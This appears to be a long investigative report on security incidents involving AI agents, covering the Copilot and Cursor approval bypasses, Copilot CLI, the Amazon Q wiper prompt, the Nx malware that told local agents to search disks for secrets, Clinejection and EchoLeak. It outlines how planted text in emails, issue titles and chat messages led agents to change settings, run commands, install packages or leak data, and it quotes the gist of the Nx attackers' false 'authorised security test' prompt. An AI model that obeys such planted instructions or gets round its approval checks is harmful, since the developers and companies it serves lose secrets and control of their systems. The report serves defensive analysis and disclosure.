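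The same researcher found that planted text could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but the right wording still tricked it reliably. VS Code also ran the models at a setting that made their answers more consistent, so an attack that worked once was easier to repeat. A more resistant model would have made the attack harder, but the agent could still have changed the approval setting.

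Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. He shares credit with Markus Vervier of Persistent Security, who also reported it, and Ari Marzuk, who seems to have found it in parallel. GitHub's researcher had used test messages dated late May, which may explain why Microsoft already knew. Microsoft released the fix on 12 August in its monthly security updates.

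### Cursor let its agent create a sensitive file

Cursor's agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, often used for settings) but not to create a new one. If a project lacked a particular settings file, planted text could get the agent to create it without approval.

The file lists the MCP servers that Cursor should start. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an agent to outside services, and an MCP server is the program that makes the connection. Cursor starts some of these programs by running a command from the file, so an attacker who can write to the file can choose a command for the developer's computer to run.

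Aim Labs, a security research team that had earlier found the EchoLeak flaw (CVE-2025-32711), also discovered this flaw and named it CurXecute. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes an attack that began with a message in a public channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Cursor fetched the message through its Slack connection, and the agent followed its instructions and added an entry containing a command to the settings file. Cursor ran the command before the developer could accept or reject the change. In the demonstration, the command only created an empty file.

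The CVE entry attributes the failed control to the missing approval for new files. Abu describes a change to Cursor's settings for the whole computer and attributes the failure to the editor saving suggested edits before the user had answered. The difference matters for the repair, because an extra approval request would not help if Cursor had already saved the file and run the command.

Aim Labs reported the problem on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. The Hacker News (2025) gives 29 July as the release date of version 1.3, which contained the patch. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136*, Aim Labs made the flaw public on 1 August.

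### Why the Cursor flaw has three scores

Sources give the Cursor flaw a score of 8.5, 8.6 or 9.8. A CVSS score is a formula applied to an analyst's judgements, and two analysts can judge the same flaw differently. If an attacker could completely compromise the secrecy, integrity and availability of the system, version 3.1 of the standard gives

$$S = 5.87 + 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U,$$

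rounded up to one decimal place. Here $V$ stands for the attack vector, $C$ for the attack's complexity, $P$ for the privileges the attacker needs beforehand and $U$ for user interaction. Each has a fixed number for every possible answer, and easier attacks get larger numbers. If the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable program itself, which the standard calls a changed scope, the formula becomes

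$$S = 1.08 \times (6.05 + 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U).$$

| Analyst and flaw | Vector | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Scope | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, for Cursor | Network (0.85) | High (0.44) | Low (0.68) | None (0.85) | Changed | 8.5 |
| NVD, for Cursor | Network (0.85) | Low (0.77) | None (0.85) | None (0.85) | Unchanged | 9.8 |
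| Microsoft, for Copilot | Local (0.55) | Low (0.77) | None (0.85) | Required (0.62) | Unchanged | 7.8 |

GitHub's own answers therefore produce a score of 8.5, although its entry lists 8.6. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* repeats the 8.6, while Tenable gives 8.5. CVELogic's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* gives 8.5, with the same answers as GitHub.

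The 9.8 score comes from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue, according to cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135*. NVD makes its own assessments from public information and also displays scores from others, according to its *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025). Intruder's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) lists both 8.5 and 9.8.

Most of the gap comes from the rating for attack complexity. Changing only GitHub's answer from "high" to "low" would raise the score to 9.9. "High" seems the better answer, because the attack depended on conditions the attacker couldn't control. The developer had to have connected a service that carried strangers' messages, and according to GitHub's description, the settings file must not already have existed.

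Cursor's flaw may be no worse than Copilot's, despite its higher score. NVD scored Cursor's flaw and Microsoft scored Copilot's, and their answers differ only on the attack vector and user interaction. But planted text could reach either agent over the internet, and a developer probably had to give either agent a task that led it to the text. A single analyst might well have given both flaws the same score.

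Social media posts also misstate severity scores. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* collects posts from May 2026 that give the Copilot flaw a score of 9.6, while Microsoft's entry gives 7.8.

Counting entries can also mislead, because one design mistake in Cursor produced two CVE numbers with different severities. *CVE-2025-54130* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the same missing approval, but for files that contain the editor's own settings, and has a score of 7.5.

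### Which version of Cursor contains the fix

Abu, The Hacker News and SecurityWeek say that Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3, but the CVE entry gives 1.3.9. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* also gives 1.3.9 for the patch, but lists only 1.2.1 and earlier as affected, without explaining the status of the versions in between. Tenable leaves the same gap and gives the older version as "1.21", probably a typo for 1.2.1.

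Perhaps "1.3" was shorthand for the whole release series, and 1.3.9 was the build Cursor checked for its advisory. The earliest 1.3 builds may also have contained only part of the fix. Cursor's release history might settle this. Until then, an investigator who finds version 1.3.2 on a computer should treat it as vulnerable, because the official entry includes it.

### What "no known exploitation" means

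The exploitation field in both entries comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA can enter "none", "public proof of concept" or "active". It entered "none" for both flaws.

Under CISA's definitions, "none" should mean that nobody has published a demonstration. But the Copilot entry already linked to Rehberger's article about 14 hours before CISA assessed the flaw. GCVE, another vulnerability catalogue, labels that link "Exploit". Aim Labs had also published its Cursor demonstration four days before CISA assessed that flaw. "Public proof of concept" would therefore have been more accurate in both cases.

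Other sources agree that there were no known attacks. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces Microsoft's assessment, which lists the Copilot flaw as not exploited and future exploitation as "less likely". Tenable says that nobody exploited the Cursor flaw before its disclosure, and gives as its reason that the researchers had reported it privately. Private reporting shows that the researchers behaved responsibly, but it doesn't rule out an attack by somebody else who found the flaw first.

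The dates beside the field show that CISA made both assessments within a day of publication. The entries still show those assessments, although Microsoft revised its part of the Copilot entry in February 2026. "None" therefore means that CISA had no evidence of attacks in August 2025. CISA might never have learned of an attack that left only an altered settings file on a developer's laptop.

Some sites add a forecast called EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the near future. CVELogic reports that the forecast for Cursor rose from 0.37 to 1.72 percent in June 2026 and interprets this as growing attacker interest. But the figure is a model's prediction, and it is still low.

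Both cases belong at step 2 of the evidence scale because they document an action that the agents could be made to take, but no known loss. Other entries need separate checks, because a CVE can also record real tampering, as CVE-2025-8217 does for Amazon's coding assistant.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

A missing CVE entry is weak evidence that a product is safe, because large vendors often decide for themselves which of their flaws receive one. Their published bug bounty rules show how they reason about prompt injection, though those rules don't determine which flaws receive a CVE.

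GitHub pays nothing for a report that only shows untrusted text influencing Copilot's output. A report may qualify for payment if the text causes a concrete breach, such as an action without the confirmation that Copilot normally requires. Microsoft usually excludes injections that affect only the attacker. It also excludes types of flaw that it is already seeking a broad fix for, so a refusal to pay doesn't always mean that Microsoft considers the flaw harmless. The August 2025 flaws in Copilot and Cursor both removed a required confirmation, so both count as concrete breaches by GitHub's standard.

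GitHub also argues that users share responsibility for what they give an agent to read. It lists prompt injection through content the user chose to feed to an AI tool as a typical example, and calls cloning (copying a project to one's own computer) "an act of trust". This makes some sense, since a person who downloads a stranger's code will often run it anyway. But developers also use assistants to inspect unfamiliar code before deciding whether to trust it, and the approval request makes that inspection reasonably safe.

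### The Copilot CLI dispute

PromptArmor, a company that monitors the security of AI products, tested this reasoning in its February 2026 report *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*. The report concerns the version of Copilot that developers use from a text terminal. PromptArmor planted instructions in a project's introductory file. When a user who had just cloned the project asked Copilot about the code, Copilot downloaded and ran a program without requesting approval.

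Copilot CLI automatically ran commands that were listed as read-only. One of these commands could start other programs, which the command checker did not detect. PromptArmor had first confirmed that the approval system was active by asking for an ordinary download, which triggered an approval request. The bypass method worked only on macOS.

PromptArmor sent its report on 25 February, and GitHub closed it the next day. In its reply, which PromptArmor quotes in full, GitHub said it had validated the findings but considered them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". It added that it might make the function stricter in the future. PromptArmor benefits commercially from alarming findings, but GitHub could easily have denied an invented quotation, so there is little reason to doubt that the reply is genuine.

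Eight days later, GitHub published the CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot CLI allows for dangerous shell expansion patterns* (2026; CVE-2026-29783). It describes a different way to make a dangerous command look read-only and lists introductory files in malicious projects as a possible source of the injection. GitHub scored it 7.5 under CVSS 4.0, which uses a different formula, so the score isn't directly comparable with Copilot's 7.8.

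| | PromptArmor's report | CVE-2026-29783 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the misleading text | A project that the user had cloned | A project's files, among other sources |
| Failed control | The check for read-only commands | The check for read-only commands |
| Possible effect | Commands run without approval | Commands run without approval |
| GitHub's response | Closed as a known issue without significant risk | CVE entry and a fix in version 0.0.423 |

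In its reply to PromptArmor, GitHub gave no reason for calling the risk minor. Perhaps it had accepted the weakness when it chose which commands to put on the list, whereas the later flaw was an unintended error in reading commands. That might explain why the two had different priorities, but the user would face the same danger from either. The reply also fits poorly with GitHub's current rules, under which an action taken without required confirmation may be eligible for a reward.

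Rapid7 describes another Copilot CLI flaw, CVE-2026-45033, in which a malicious repository hidden inside a project could run commands without the user's approval. GitHub fixed it in version 1.0.43. A flaw could therefore receive a CVE number even when the user had chosen to download the malicious material.

PromptArmor's case belongs at step 2 even without a number, because its researchers ran the attack on a released product and the vendor validated it. It is harder to establish whether the flaw was fixed. According to Kodem, version 0.0.423 requires approval for the patterns described in CVE-2026-29783, blocks dangerous ones outright and instructs the model to refuse them. But PromptArmor used a different method, so an investigator would have to repeat its test with a harmless program to find out whether a later version stops the attack.

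### Safeguards added since

Microsoft extended its August fix on 11 September with Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), which made the agent ask before editing certain sensitive files. By default, these include dotfiles, files in common system folders and anything outside the project. GitHub (2025) announced the change the following day as "an additional layer of safety".

The release also changed the setting that approves everything automatically. Microsoft had noticed that people were turning it on without considering the consequences, and that some wrongly believed they needed it to approve terminal commands. The company gave the setting a clearer name, required anyone who wanted it to turn it on again, and added a prominent warning at first use. The new name could stop an old attack that relied on the previous name, but an attacker could easily look up the new one.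 The confirmation before changes to settings files is therefore the more important protection.

GitHub's researcher also found two tools that could send a developer's access token to an outside website without confirmation. Both now require confirmation before opening a new address. GitHub recommends that developers open code they don't yet trust in VS Code's restricted mode, which turns off Copilot's chat, or run the agent inside an isolated container. A container limits which files a command can reach, even if every approval check fails.

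Cursor made a related change in version 1.3. Earlier versions trusted an approved MCP server by name, even if somebody later changed the command behind that name. According to The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), the editor now requires approval again whenever an entry in the settings file changes. SecurityWeek reports that version 1.3 also addressed ways around Cursor's list of forbidden commands, after the security company Backslash found at least four.

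Cursor's protection for sensitive files later turned out to have another gap. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) explains that the check was case-sensitive, while some computers ignore case in file names. An attacker could use planted text to exploit that difference, change a protected file and run code. The flaw affected versions up to 1.6.23, and Cursor fixed it in 1.7. A developer who had installed 1.3.9 to fix the original flaw could therefore still have been vulnerable to a very similar attack.

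## Following a chain of systems: coding agents in supply-chain attacks

An attacker exploiting the flaws in Copilot or Cursor had to get a particular developer's agent to read hostile text. A supply-chain attack can reach thousands of developers at once, because the attacker tampers with software that they install from a trusted source. Between July 2025 and February 2026, three such attacks involved coding agents. They targeted Amazon's assistant Q, the build tool Nx and the coding agent Cline. Reports on all three described AI as central to the attack, although in one case no model ever received the attacker's text.

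An investigator can assess how much an agent contributed to an attack by dividing the attack into steps, each of which gave the attacker something needed for the next. Each step needs its own evidence, since proof that a harmful package reached the public doesn't show how the attacker became able to publish it. The investigator then identifies the steps that required a model to comply and asks whether the attack would still have worked if the model had refused.

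### Amazon Q: a prompt that never reached the model

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In July 2025, an intruder added a destructive prompt to the assistant's VS Code extension, and AWS shipped it in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the extension had been installed more than 964,000 times. That total includes all installs since the extension's launch, so it doesn't show how many computers received the altered version.

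The attack had five links:

1. The intruder stole an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. AWS (2025) traces the theft to CodeBuild, its service for building software automatically. Outsiders could propose changes to the extension's public code, and code in a proposal could copy the token from CodeBuild's memory.
2. The token carried permission to change the project itself. On 13 July, an account named lkmanka58 stored the prompt there and, 20 minutes later, altered the packaging script so that official releases would include it.
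3. AWS released version 1.84.0 on 17 July.
4. When a developer started the extension, the injected code tried to call Q's command-line agent with its approval setting off. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.
5. A syntax error made the call fail.

The times come from Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, based it largely on GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity that preserved traces of material since deleted from the project.

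The incident is no evidence that Amazon Q can resist a destructive prompt, because Q never had the chance to refuse this one. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), which carries Amazon's own description, says that the injected code ran when the extension started but failed to make a successful call to the agent. Wiz's *CodeBreach* also says that the code executed on users' machines. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* describes this last link differently, saying that structural flaws prevented the assistant from interpreting the prompt as executable input. A reader could wrongly conclude from that account that the model saw the text and did nothing.

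AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) concludes that the code changed nothing in customers' systems. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted by The Stack, objected that AWS couldn't know this. The prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the same computer, where AWS would not see them. However, AWS based its conclusion on an inspection of the code, and an error that always breaks the call would protect every machine. Quinn's objection would be strong if the attack had worked on some machines and failed on others. Anyone who kept a copy of version 1.84.0 can test whether the call always fails by running it on an isolated computer, and can confirm that they have the right release with the digital fingerprint AWS published.

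Bargury was also concerned that the stolen token gave access to several AWS developer tools, a risk the syntax error didn't remove. He asked AWS to publish the token's exact permissions and the proposal used to extract it. The intruder claimed to have submitted that proposal in late June from "a random account". Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the project that month and found none, but that search would miss a proposal submitted from a different account. mbgsec (2025), the blog where his analysis first appeared, adds that there were no deleted proposals in June. That doesn't rule out the intruder's story either. The Stack describes how an attacker can replace the malicious version of a proposal as soon as CodeBuild has run it, leaving a harmless-looking proposal behind.

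### The intruder's motive and Amazon's disclosure

404 Media broke the story on 23 July in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The intruder told the outlet that the prompt was "a wiper designed to be defective", planted to see whether Amazon would admit to poor security. The intruder's care with the rest of the attack gives this claim some support. The altered script fetched the prompt only for official builds, so ordinary tests would not reveal it, and the change carried the same description as a harmless one by somebody else. Someone that careful might also have checked the line that called the agent. But an attacker whose attempt had failed by accident would also have good reason to call the failure deliberate. A working version saved before the release would have been better evidence that the defect was intentional.

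Amazon did not do especially well on the intruder's supposed test. It released a clean version, 1.85.0, about 31 hours after the altered one. Its security bulletin is dated 23 July, the day of the press report, although AWSInsider gives the date as 19 July. If 23 July is right, AWS replaced the release four days before it told customers why. McLaughlin, a reporter for The Information, judged that AWS had failed to own up. According to SC Media, AWS said in the first bulletin only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved code modification. In the 25 July version, AWS said it had distributed malicious code with the extension. Investigators should save each version of such a bulletin with its date, because the later wording changes what the company has admitted.

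If the call had worked and the model had refused, the prompt would have deleted nothing. But the intruder didn't need the model, because the injected code already ran on developers' computers and a few ordinary lines in it could have deleted files directly. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI was "the bait" rather than the problem.

The attack reaches step 3 of the evidence scale, an attempt in the wild, but it doesn't pass the three tests for a jailbreak case because no agent acted.

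### Nx: how the attackers got in

In the Nx attack, agents did receive the attackers' text, and many complied. JavaScript developers use Nx to build their software, and *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reports that it has 4.6 million weekly downloads. On 26 August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx on npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages.

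The break-in itself involved no language model. In *S1ngularity*, the post-mortem by Nx's maintainers, Strumpflohner (2025) explains that an automated job checked the title of every proposed change and passed it to a command shell without making it safe, so the shell would run any commands an attacker wrote in a title. The attackers used the permissions this gave them to run Nx's publishing job with their own script and steal the npm token.

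Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the flawed job to 21 August. The security researcher Adnan Khan publicly pointed out the flaw that day, and the team tried to undo the change the next day. But the flawed job remained reachable, and the attackers extracted the token on 24 August. The main malicious package was live for four hours, the figure Strumpflohner gives for all the malicious packages. Two smaller ones stayed up for almost twelve hours, until 6:20 the next morning, according to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *MAL-2025-41443*.

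### What the agents did on victims' computers

Each altered package ran a script during installation. Most of that script was ordinary malware, and it gave the agents one task.

| Task | Done by |
|---|---|
| Collect GitHub and npm credentials and other settings | Ordinary code |
| Search the disk for interesting files and list where they are | Coding agents |
| Read the listed files and upload everything to a public GitHub project | Ordinary code |
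| Make the computer shut down when the developer opens a terminal | Ordinary code |

The script looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, three agents that developers run from a terminal, and started them with options that turn off approval. The Copilot attack needed planted text to change a setting, but this script was already running on the computer and could choose the options when it launched the agent.

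*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, examines data from more than a thousand victims and shows how many conditions had to be met before an agent was useful to the attackers.

| Condition | What Wiz found |
|---|---|
| The computer has an agent | About 50% had at least one. Most of these had Claude, about 15% had Gemini and 5% had Q |
| The agent works | Some accounts had run out of credit or had faulty credentials. In some cases Claude required approval before it would accept the option that skips approvals |
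| The model complies | Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests. Q behaved similarly, and Gemini refused less often |
| The agent can reach the files | Gemini's default limits on folders stopped almost a quarter of its runs |
| The search finds something useful | Many agents searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files |

Two of these obstacles, Claude's approval requirement for the risky option and Gemini's folder limits, were software controls. The share of Gemini runs stopped by folder limits was about the same as the share of Claude runs stopped by refusal, even though Gemini refused less often.

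GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked credentials, looked at 366 systems where the malware had targeted agents. On 95 of them, or 26 percent, an agent wrote the requested list. GitGuardian suggests that many agents refused, and some did so explicitly. But an agent without credit also writes no list, so the other 74 percent is not a refusal rate.

Wiz reports that agents led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases, but this probably isn't equivalent to the other company's similar figure. Wiz found such files for 225 of more than a thousand victims, only about half of whom had an agent. Among those who did, the share would be up to about 45 percent. The two companies may have used different samples or counted different machines as targets. Until someone compares the data, "about a quarter" shouldn't serve as a success rate for the agents themselves.

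### The attackers' changing prompts

Wiz found three versions of the prompt in the main Nx package. In the first, the attackers asked the agent for files connected with cryptocurrency wallets and passwords, and listed places to look. In the second, they claimed the agent was carrying out an authorised security test and asked for a much wider range of text files. In the third, they dropped that claim, described the agent as a file-search tool and concentrated on configuration files.

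According to Wiz, the false claim of authority backfired because mentioning a security test led to refusals. Wiz doesn't give a refusal rate for each version, so the size of this effect is unknown. The attackers could have noticed the effect, since their script uploaded the agents' answers along with the stolen data.

Releases of the first and second prompts overlapped, although Wiz describes the changes as an evolution. According to StepSecurity's list of publication times, the second prompt first appeared at 11:54 p.m. UTC, but a package with the first prompt came out at 12:16 a.m., one minute before another package with the second. The third prompt followed at 12:37. The attackers may have been comparing two wordings, or one of them may have packaged an old file by mistake.

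The second prompt is the clearest jailbreak of the three, because it used a false claim of permission to get past the model's training. The other two were plain requests that hid the theft. They also pass the language test, though less obviously, because developers train the models not to help thieves. None of the computers' owners had agreed to the search. The malware's code contains the prompts, and the uploaded files show their effect, so the attack reaches step 4.

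### What refusal would have prevented

The malware published the secrets of more than 1,700 users, and Wiz counted over 2,000 unique secrets that investigators confirmed as valid. Agents located over 20,000 of the stolen files, but Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in them. If both counts cover roughly the same victims, the agents contributed less than 5 percent of the secrets. Most of these were for AI services and cloud platforms, and Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency information.

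Even if every model had refused, the attackers would therefore still have obtained almost everything they took. They could also have carried out the next phase, in which they used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private projects public from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. Almost 90 percent of the stolen tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the leaked data, so revoking them sooner would have prevented far more harm than training the models better.

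Even a small share of the secrets could have done a lot of damage, because a single cloud credential may give access to a whole company's systems. The Hacker News (2026) describes a later attack on one victim by a group that Google calls UNC6426. The group started with a developer's stolen GitHub token and, within 72 hours, had created an administrator account in the victim's AWS systems, copied its files and destroyed data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says the attackers used language models to automate the collection of credentials. Wiz likewise says in its threat database that the malware used an installed AI tool to harvest data, including GitHub tokens.

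These summaries probably overstate the agent's role in the crucial link. Gooding and colleagues read the malware's code and found that it requested the GitHub token directly from GitHub's command-line program. A file that an agent listed might have contained a second token, so the agent may have mattered for this victim. The uploaded data could settle this because the malware stored tokens and file contents in separate fields.

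### Cline: an instruction in an issue title

In the third attack, a model's compliance made every later step possible. Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to sort new GitHub issues, which are public messages that users post to report bugs. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent that read it could run commands.

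Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how an outsider could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title includes an instruction to install a certain package. Cline's software copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs the attacker's script during installation. Claude has no opportunity to inspect the script first.
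3. The script fills the cache, a store of files that the project's automated jobs share. GitHub then deletes older files to make room, and the script puts altered copies in their place.
4. Cline's nightly release job loads the altered files, so the attacker's code runs where the publishing credentials are.
5. The attacker copies the credentials. Those for nightly versions can also publish regular releases.

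The first link was an indirect prompt injection, delivered in a stranger's bug report. The sorting job that read it was dangerous because it shared a cache with a more powerful job. It had no publishing credentials and could not change Cline's code, so anyone who reviewed its permissions alone might have thought it fairly safe. Willison (2026) makes the same point in *Clinejection* about its lack of important secrets.

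Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. He published his findings on 9 February. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) confirms that the company acted only after Khan published, removing the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes.

On 17 February, somebody used a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

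### Which links are proven

Khan and Rizwan agree about the flaw, but Rizwan credits Khan's analysis, so their agreement is not strong corroboration. Neither account proves that anyone exploited it. Rizwan describes the early steps in the attack as things an attacker "could" do, then moves to the stolen token. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly job and called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious entry point, but wrote that the initial route was unclear.

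Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered important missing evidence, a deleted issue from 28 January, by searching GH Archive with an AI-assisted investigation tool. The issue's original title contained an instruction much like those in Khan's tests. An account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own accounts opened the issue, then closed it within about five minutes and changed the title to "user error".

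| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sent the agent a hostile title | The issue in GH Archive and the agent's published settings | Proven |
| Claude installed the attacker's package | Claude complied in all of Khan's tests on a copy of the project, but there is no public log of the real run | Very likely |
| The attacker altered the cache | The nightly job failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a tool Khan had published | Likely |
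| The nightly job gave away the npm token | Cline confirms that someone had the token, but its account doesn't show how they got it | Theft proven, route likely |
| Somebody published version 2.3.0 | Cline's admission and its comparison of the package with the previous release | Proven |

The log of the 28 January sorting job would show whether Claude requested the installation. Cline may still have the log, but none of these accounts reproduces it. The attacker's script would also help. Bargury writes in one place that he could not recover the script and in another that he recovered it from preserved copies.

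The case should stay at step 3 under the rule applied to AIXBT until such evidence appears, although its cause is much better supported. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* also says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent.

The date of the recovered issue shows that the attempt took place twelve days before Khan's disclosure, and only the use of the token came after it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a common version of the story, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but Cline had removed the agent by then. The attacker therefore didn't get the idea from the published article, and probably copied the technique from Khan's test project, which Khan confirmed to Bargury had been publicly visible.

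### The token that Cline failed to withdraw

Cline could have stopped the last step of the attack even after the theft. Its staff replaced the publishing credentials on 9 February, but they deleted the wrong npm token. According to Rizwan, they checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not include the exposed one.

Khan's timeline includes a warning that Rizwan leaves out. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token, but the attacker used one of them six days later.

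The two accounts don't quite agree about OpenVSX. Rizwan says Cline had successfully replaced that credential on 9 February, the day before the email. The sender may have been bluffing or may not have tried the credential recently. But the sender was right about npm when Cline was wrong, so settling this would take more than Cline's word, such as a record from OpenVSX of when the old token stopped working.

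AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Clinejection* says that the altered package reached approximately 4,000 developer machines. It is a weak source for the number, but the scale is plausible. A report on the AI Incident Database's page gives Cline's program about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The 4,000 figure could be an estimate based on the same calculation. However, downloads don't equal machines, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

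Those users suffered little harm. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter who wanted to demonstrate the flaw, partly because the same account had tested a practice project at the software company New Relic a day earlier. The harmless addition fits that theory. But the people who installed the package had not agreed to take part in a demonstration, and the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware.

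### If Claude had refused

Claude could have closed this route to Cline's credentials by refusing to install the package, but it would have had to refuse every time, because the attacker opened and closed further test issues until 31 January. A model that refuses often but not always gives poor protection against someone who can open another issue for free, and how often it refuses has to be measured separately.

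Rizwan concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run commands too. David C tells designers to assume this worst case. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and using a few necessary GitHub functions, which would have left it unable to install anything.

The Nx break-in also began with a title. Nx's maintainers could have made their job treat the title strictly as data, but Cline's maintainers had no equally reliable way to make a language model do the same.

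### Repairs to the release process

All three companies changed how they protect publishing access. Nx and Cline both stopped using long-lived npm tokens. Nx now requires a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication. Cline removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using the shared cache in its release jobs, and now checks that old credentials no longer work after it replaces them.

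Cline's new releases carry a signed record of the code and the automated job that produced them, but this helps only if somebody checks it. The missing signature on the malicious Nx packages helped the maintainers discover the attack, although users could still install the packages from npm. Nx has since added its own checks to some of its tools.

AWS built Amazon Q 1.84.0 from its official code through its normal process, so a signature check would not have revealed the malicious code. Someone would have had to notice the change to the packaging script before the release. Zenity Labs observed that three people reviewed the removal of the malicious code, more than was usual for the project.

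AWS also added protection against copying tokens from CodeBuild's memory, but it still advises customers not to automatically build code changes proposed by strangers, since a build runs whatever code they contain. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed a similar weakness in four of its own public projects, where the filters meant to admit only trusted contributors were too loose. An outsider who obtained a suitable account number could have gained administrator rights over those projects without manipulating an AI model.

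## Judging a flaw nobody is known to have used: office assistants

The Nx and Cline attackers left malicious packages behind, so nobody doubts that those attacks took place. For several serious flaws in office assistants, there is no similar evidence that anyone used them. In each case, researchers showed that an outsider could get the assistant to give away a company's private data, the vendor fixed the flaw, and no victim came forward. The best known is EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity in June 2025. Victims may not have come forward because nobody used the flaw, or because nobody noticed the attack. To decide which is more likely, an investigator needs to know how the attack worked and who could have seen it.

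### How a stranger's email reaches the assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub Copilot, answers employees' questions inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. Its language model does not contain the company's internal data, so other software first searches that data and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Ravia leads the research team, then called Aim Labs, that discovered EchoLeak.

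Many retrieval systems turn each question and each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system then compares the question $q$ with every passage $d$ by a measure such as

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert},$$

and passes the closest matches to the model. Microsoft doesn't publish the details of Copilot's search, so Ravia only assumes that it works in roughly this way.

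The formula does not depend on who wrote the passage. If an employee asks about parental leave, a stranger's email about parental leave may match the question as closely as the staff handbook does. Although only employees can ask Copilot questions, anyone can email an employee, and that email can end up in the same context as the company's confidential files.

Because an attacker can't know what the employee will ask, Aim Labs wrote an email covering many common workplace topics, and Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on several of them. The attack worked in the demonstration, but Ravia doesn't report how many questions the team tried or how many brought up the email, so its reliability is unknown.

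### EchoLeak in outline

The attack had four steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions that looked like ordinary business.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the search retrieved the email along with private material.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put the web address of an image into its answer. The address contained private data from Copilot's context.
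4. The employee's client, the program that displays the answer, tried to load the image and so sent the address to the attacker's server.

The last step works because a web address can carry information. If a program requests a picture named after a password, the server's owner learns the password even if no such picture exists. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, but it didn't need to, because the client requested the picture.

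Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The employee does have to use Copilot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists this among the conditions for the attack. But *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives an account from Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, in which Copilot scans emails in the background. Ravia also worked for Aim Security and describes the retrieval in much more detail, so his version, in which a question comes first, is more reliable.

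Microsoft had built several defences against this kind of theft, and the attack got past four of them.

| Defence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A classifier for injected instructions | To keep hostile text from reaching the model |
| Removal of outside links from answers | To keep the employee from following a link to an attacker's site |
| A list of approved addresses for images | To stop the client from contacting an unknown server, even if the model wrote its address |
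| References to the sources of an answer | To let the employee see which emails and files Copilot had used |

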